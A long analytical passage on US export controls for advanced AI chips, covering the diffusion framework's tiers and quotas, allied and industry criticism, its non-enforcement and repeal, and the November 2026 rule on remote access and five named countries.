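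The critics' argument is stronger over a longer period, or if chips become plentiful. Glueck compares AI with 5G networks. Huawei sold telecoms equipment cheaply with help from the Chinese state, and its customers later found it too expensive to replace. For now the comparison fails because Huawei cannot supply enough AI chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's output of computing power could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese-made memory.

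Harithas expected the quotas to push many buyers towards American cloud companies. Owners of half-empty data centres would need tenants who could get chips, and moving software off Nvidia's platform is expensive. If he was right, the Semiconductor Industry Association had more reason to fear a "global oligopoly" of a few large cloud companies than buyers switching to Huawei in large numbers.

A better test began in November 2026, when Nvidia halted chip shipments to South-East Asia (The National, *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown*, 2026). A halt is harsher than a quota, so it should drive more buyers to China. If few buyers sign large contracts with Huawei and receive the chips, the critics' prediction will look weak.

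### Allies in the middle tier

The European Commission objected on the day BIS announced the framework. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* described the EU as an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". The Commission had a political stake as well as an economic one, because it had to defend the 17 member states outside the first tier. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists these states, which include Austria and Slovenia. Members of the Parliament complained that the tiers split the EU's single market.

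The split would also have affected competition inside the first tier. A German cloud company could have bought chips for a data centre in Frankfurt without a licence, while a Polish competitor would have needed one for any large order there because its headquarters were in Warsaw. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, the Polish Institute of International Affairs expected leading companies to build less in Poland.

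American critics cited other examples. In *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, Senator Wicker's office complained about the exclusion of Israel. Glueck noted that Israel was in the same tier as Yemen, and that Switzerland and Poland had been in the top tier in the leaked draft. The Semiconductor Industry Association counted more than 20 NATO allies in the middle tier. The correct number is 19, still more than half of the alliance's 32 members.

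BIS said it had chosen countries partly for their measures against diversion. Harithas thought some loyal allies had failed this test because they lacked the staff or the willingness to enforce controls on re-exports. That would be a sensible reason, but BIS did not explain its decision for each country, so Portugal and Poland could not tell what they needed to fix. Supporters conceded more on this point than on any other. The Carnegie article that defended the tiers argued for putting the whole EU in the first one.

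There is less evidence of economic damage. Smith announced a $700 million expansion of Microsoft's Polish data centres in February 2025, a month after the framework appeared. The EU later pledged to buy $40 billion worth of American AI chips, according to Digital Watch's *EU Parliament challenges US-EU Trade deal while rallying around digital autonomy*, but it did so under threat of a 30% tariff, so the pledge is weak evidence of goodwill. Critics would have a stronger case if they could name projects that companies cancelled or moved out of middle-tier countries between January and May 2025.

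### Complexity and the capacity of BIS

Nvidia put the framework's length at more than 200 pages, Glueck at 168, and Smith at 41 in the dense columns of the Federal Register. Companies also had to work out how it fitted with other regulations, which was often harder than reading it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association argued that a country packaging chips for the rest of the world might exceed its quota without gaining any usable computing power. An unfinished chip may cross several borders before anyone can use it, and the association said each crossing could count against another country's quota. In a separate rule published on 16 January 2025, BIS presumed that many unfinished chips were meant for data centres. The framework's exception for manufacturing would probably have covered many of these shipments, but it did not cover repair or refurbishment. Some packaging companies could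 not have calculated a chip's TPP, because BIS did not let them rely on figures from designers it had not approved.

Validated companies had to meet the FedRAMP High security standards. Glueck wrote that one of the FedRAMP High controls requires data centres to be in places under US jurisdiction. Read literally, this control would have disqualified foreign data centres. BIS can hardly have intended that, since it created validated status for data centres abroad, but companies needed a clear answer before spending billions of dollars.

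Even some supporters of export controls objected to the framework's complexity. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Mike Rounds defended controls as a way to keep AI infrastructure in the United States, but their letter to the Secretaries of State and Commerce said the framework had been "rightfully criticized" as too complex.

BIS also had to run the system, and the Semiconductor Industry Association doubted that it had the resources at a time when the federal government was cutting staff. TechNet, another industry group, asked the government to fund BIS properly in its *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). Grunewald and Fist's count of export control officers in Asia supports those doubts.

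But a shortage of staff is also an argument against negotiating with each country separately, as the Carnegie Endowment article pointed out. Harithas thought the framework might free BIS staff for enforcement, because small orders and validated companies would not need a licence for each shipment. Whether it would have done so depends on how many companies would have applied and how long BIS would have taken to decide. Commerce dropped the framework before the compliance date, so nobody found out. BIS could still partly answer the question by publishing how many applications for validated status it received before May 2025 and how far it got in reviewing them.

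### No comment period beforehand

BIS published the framework without first proposing it for public comment. Trade associations complained about this to President Biden in NFTC's *Association Letter on Export Controls to POTUS* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) objected to the lack of "any meaningful input from industry" in the *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025). BIS accepted comments after publication, until the day companies had to start complying. SIA filed its comments a month early to give the Trump administration time to use them.

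BIS did not have to propose the framework and take comments before issuing it, because Congress has exempted export controls from that usual requirement. Nvidia's charge that officials drafted the framework "in secret" is too strong. Five associations, including the chip industry's, objected to the draft in SIIA's *AI Export Control IFR Coalition Letter* (2024). In early January a group representing Amazon, Microsoft and Meta also objected, as Freifeld reported for Reuters. Glueck criticised the leaked text in detail more than a week before BIS published the final version. But foreign governments and smaller companies had fewer ways to learn about the rule in advance.

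Supporters thought the matter was urgent. On 2 January 2025 the House China Select Committee (2025) told Commerce that China was getting access to American chips through foreign subsidiaries and cloud services, and that the United States needed a global response. Anthropic later warned that Chinese firms would use any pause to stockpile. That is a good reason to require licences immediately, but a weaker reason to fix quotas for three years without asking chip makers how unfinished chips would count. BIS could have imposed a temporary licence requirement and taken comments on the rest.

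Nobody can know how much a comment period would have changed the rule. The association's example of unfinished chips is the sort of problem manufacturers notice quickly, and BIS printed two different figures for one of its thresholds on model weights. Records of BIS's meetings with companies in 2024 would show whether the agency heard such warnings and rejected them, or never asked.

### A technology base of their own

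Harithas thought Huawei was one to two generations behind Nvidia and could not fill the gap soon. He worried instead about middle-tier governments, which he expected to use their quotas while concluding that they should depend less on Washington. They might then pool their computing power and design simpler chips for particular industrial tasks, perhaps with RISC-V, an open standard for processor design. These chips would be worse than Nvidia's but good enough for many purposes.

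Open-weight models offered another way around the framework, because BIS did not control published weights. Harithas feared that middle-tier countries would build on Chinese open models and that China would come to lead open development. He expected these countries to work on smaller, more efficient models rather than train the largest ones themselves, because they would have to rent the chips and a customer could not prove before training that it would publish the weights afterwards.

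Castro also criticised the treatment of open models, but for its effect on American companies. He argued that developers of closed models would face burdens that foreign competitors could avoid by using open ones. The threshold for closed models partly reduced this problem, because it rose with the best open model and so exempted smaller closed ones.

Harithas thought the framework would last only while complying cost less than switching, alternatives to American technology stayed inefficient, and China's AI industry did not advance faster than Washington expected. He also thought the Trump administration would probably keep and expand the framework. It did not, so the pressure he described never built up. His worry remains a conjecture, and confirming it would require evidence of governments that could have bought American chips but paid for weaker domestic ones instead. Malaysia's interest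 in Huawei is not such evidence, since its government would still depend on a foreign supplier.

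## The repeal and the rules that followed

The Trump administration stopped enforcing the framework in May 2025 but did not repeal it until November 2026. For those eighteen months, companies could ignore most of it even though it was still law. Officials later disagreed about whether this had let Chinese-owned companies outside China buy the most powerful American chips without a licence.

### The announcement of May 2025

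The Commerce Department announced the rescission in a press release on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, and told its enforcement officers not to apply the framework. Its reasons were similar to the industry's. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) quotes BIS as saying the framework would have "stifled American innovation", and reports that BIS also objected to the burden on companies. BIS added that the tiers would have hurt relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status".

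Commerce promised a replacement but did not describe it. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* lists several possibilities, including stricter worldwide licensing without tiers, controls on smuggling routes in South-East Asia, and negotiations with individual governments. The administration began with negotiations and added controls on South-East Asia a year and a half later.

BIS also issued three guidance documents that day, which explained existing rules and did not replace the quotas. One warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export rules. Another warned suppliers that they might need a licence to provide chips or cloud services for training a Chinese AI model if they knew the model was meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The third listed signs of diversion, such as a data centre that cannot show it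 has enough power and cooling for the chips it has ordered. Kharon, a research firm that tracks sanctions and export controls, took the documents as a sign that BIS would aim more narrowly at China.

A press release cannot repeal a regulation. The web version of Commerce's release said the department had "announced" a rescission, while a PDF dated one day earlier said it had "initiated" one. In February 2026 BIS sent a replacement rule to the White House for review but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had described the planned replacement as "a more streamlined framework" for sending American AI technology abroad.

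GAO, the congressional audit office, then considered whether Commerce should have notified Congress in 2025. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must submit a rule to both houses and to the head of GAO before the rule takes effect, and Congress has 60 days to reject it by a special procedure. Commerce argued that the press release was only a first step. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (GAO, 2026) accepted this argument for the planned repeal but not for the decision to stop enforcing the framework. Commerce had given its officers a definite order, which in practice freed companies from licensing and reporting duties that were still law. GAO therefore concluded that the decision was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted. But GAO cannot make an agency enforce a regulation, so nothing changed for exporters.

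### Deals and promotion instead of tiers

With the quotas out of use, the administration went back to negotiating with individual governments. It agreed on a framework for AI cooperation with the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, but took more than a year to write it into the export rules. In July 2026, BIS removed the Emirates from its lists of countries of concern for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons, and added the country to a list of close partners (BIS 2026). The Emirati government and approved companies could then get advanced chips without a licence. This was close to first-tier treatment, except that companies needed approval.

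Saudi Arabia signed an AI partnership with the United States in November 2025. That month, Commerce authorised the Saudi company Humain and the Emirati company G42 to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Either purchase would have exceeded the framework's three-year quota for a whole middle-tier country, equal to about 21,900 of the less powerful B200s.

The administration also relaxed its policy towards China. Until January 2026, BIS applied a presumption of denial to any application to sell China a chip like Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. That range includes the H200 but not the B200, which has about 36,000 TPP. An independent laboratory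 in the United States had to test the chips first. For each product, the total computing power an exporter sold to China also had to stay below half of what it sold to American customers.

BIS still presumed denial for Chinese-owned companies in other countries. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for Shanghai than for a data centre in Malaysia. This is hard to justify if the aim was to limit China's computing power, since the company could use the chips in either place.

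In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program to help American firms compete for customers abroad. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, cloud services, models and applications, and the government can support them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The companies still need any licence that the export rules require.

### Chinese-owned companies outside China

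The decision not to enforce the framework also cast doubt on an older rule. Suppose the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company wanted to buy H100s in the summer of 2025.

From November 2023, the seller would have needed a licence. Sales to Malaysia generally did not require one, but section 744.23 of the export regulations did for advanced chips going to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in a third-tier country. In January 2025 the framework required a licence for the strongest chips in every country, so BIS no longer needed to list those chips separately for Chinese-owned buyers. It moved them into the worldwide requirement in section 742.6 and left only weaker chips in section 744.23.

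Then BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement. The provision about Chinese-owned buyers no longer covered H100s, and the provision that did was part of the framework BIS had told its officers not to apply. An exporter could have concluded that nobody would enforce a licence requirement for this sale.

BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirms that the framework moved the strongest chips from one section to the other. But BIS denied that this had changed anything for Chinese-owned buyers. It argued that their licence requirement was older than the framework, so the decision not to enforce had never applied to it. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), issued in June, adds that the guidance covers servers containing the chips.

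Sources disagree on whether the rules had been clear before the guidance. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity created by the rollback. Trump administration officials disputed whether a gap had ever existed, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Tech Times put the possible gap at 18 months, but only about twelve and a half months passed between the announcement and the guidance.

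The seller always legally needed a licence, because section 742.6 remained in force. It was unclear whether BIS was enforcing that requirement, and the evidence is mixed. The H200 rule supports BIS's position, since in January 2026 the agency was still applying a presumption of denial to Chinese-owned companies abroad. But less than three weeks before BIS published its guidance, GAO still described a "blanket non-enforcement policy", even though it had asked Commerce for its views. An exporter could have read the policy the same way.

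BIS did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had. It is hard to tell whether the gap mattered much without a count of the chips these companies bought that year. Licence records and Nvidia's sales records could settle this.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS released the replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November, when it appeared in the Federal Register (91 FR 74970). The rule repeals the framework's worldwide licence requirement and adds narrower controls, mainly on remote access and on five countries. A week earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, which US officials suspect of diverting chips to China.

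In its press release, BIS (2026) credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with ordering and writing the new rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said they had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

#### Renting chips to Chinese companies

BIS took the position in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power is not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that could not have bought them.

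The new rule gets around this by controlling the chips themselves. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that gives companies headquartered in the third tier, or with an ultimate parent there, access to more than 12 million TPP. If the data centre takes on such customers later, its operator needs the licence. BIS considers applications case by case.

The limit equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. It applies to a single data centre or to several that share their workload over a network, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a cluster across buildings. A data centre would reach the limit sooner if BIS counted all its Chinese tenants together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies to comment on both the threshold and the method of aggregation.

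At 40% of their theoretical 16-bit speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the framework's threshold for controlled models. But models trained with less computing can still be powerful. DeepSeek trained V3 in about two months with roughly 2,000 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. Because the rule limits how much computing power a customer can use at once but not for how long, a Chinese company renting just under the limit could do the same amount of computing in about five months.

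BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what online shops and social media show their users. ByteDance could benefit, since its apps depend on recommendations and it has used a lot of data-centre capacity in Malaysia. But ByteDance also trains language models, and a data-centre operator may find it hard to tell which chips are used for which purpose. Customers could also hide their ownership behind shell companies. BIS requires data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, but it will probably need more staff to check that they do.

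#### Five countries and an exemption

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. All five were in the framework's middle tier. For Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, the rule restores the licence requirements that existed before the framework. These groups are BIS's lists of countries that raise national-security or missile concerns or are under a US arms embargo. Exports to most other countries no longer need a licence, so the Polish cloud company that wanted 60,000 H100s could now buy them all.

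Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in the five countries if the exporter reports to BIS, which Stan says it must do monthly. The framework's 7% limit, which threatened Oracle's plans for Malaysia, is gone. A Malaysian cloud company competing with Oracle would need a licence for its chips, even for an order small enough for the framework's exception. This gives large American cloud companies a greater advantage in Malaysia than the framework did.

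The Carnegie Endowment article that defended the tiers had warned that controls on known smuggling routes would push smugglers elsewhere. India, for example, is not among the five countries, although Kondi traced some suspicious shipments through it. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Commerce also threatened import restrictions and a lower status in the export rules for countries that tolerate evasion. These powers may help, but Commerce can use them only after it notices a new route, while the framework covered every route from the start.

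#### What survived

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the framework's exception for chips in production and the worldwide reach of its rule on chips made abroad with American technology. It removed the control on model weights. A company can therefore send the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to a middle-tier country without the licence that the framework would have required. The new rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent the chips to train such a model, but it does not protect a model that someone else has trained.

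| | Framework | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries where the strongest chips need a licence | All, with exceptions | Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, plus five named countries |
| National quota | 790,000,000 TPP for 2025–27 in the middle tier | None |
| Validated US companies abroad | At most 25% of their chips outside the first tier and 7% in one country | No share limits; exempt in the five countries if the exporter reports |
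| Chinese-owned companies outside China | Licence required, denial presumed | Licence still required |
| Remote access for Chinese companies | Limits on training models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Licence needed above 12,000,000 TPP |
| Weights of closed models | Licence required above a training threshold | No control |
| Foreign-made chips based on US technology | Covered worldwide | Covered worldwide |

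The new rule also tightens the checks that chip factories and packaging companies must make. These companies must presume that many advanced chips are meant for data centres, and BIS reduced the ways to rebut that presumption when the chip's designer is in a country that now needs licences.

### First reactions

In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, Representative John Moolenaar, praised the government for closing "dangerous export control loopholes". Congress was already working on the same problem. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the House had passed Representative Michael Lawler's bill to extend export controls to remote access. Senators had proposed tracking AI chips and letting Congress review licences for China. A law would be harder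 to undo than a BIS rule, which a later administration could stop enforcing by issuing another press release.

The law firm Morrison Foerster was more critical, calling some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deployments "contestable". This matters because operators could now face questions about chips they rented to Chinese companies when BIS did not consider that an export.

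As in January 2025, BIS issued the rule before taking comments. It also gave exporters much less time than the framework, which allowed four months before most duties began. The licence requirement for the five countries applied on publication, with a 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way. Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The comment period ends on 19 January, so BIS will have less than a month to consider objections before that deadline.
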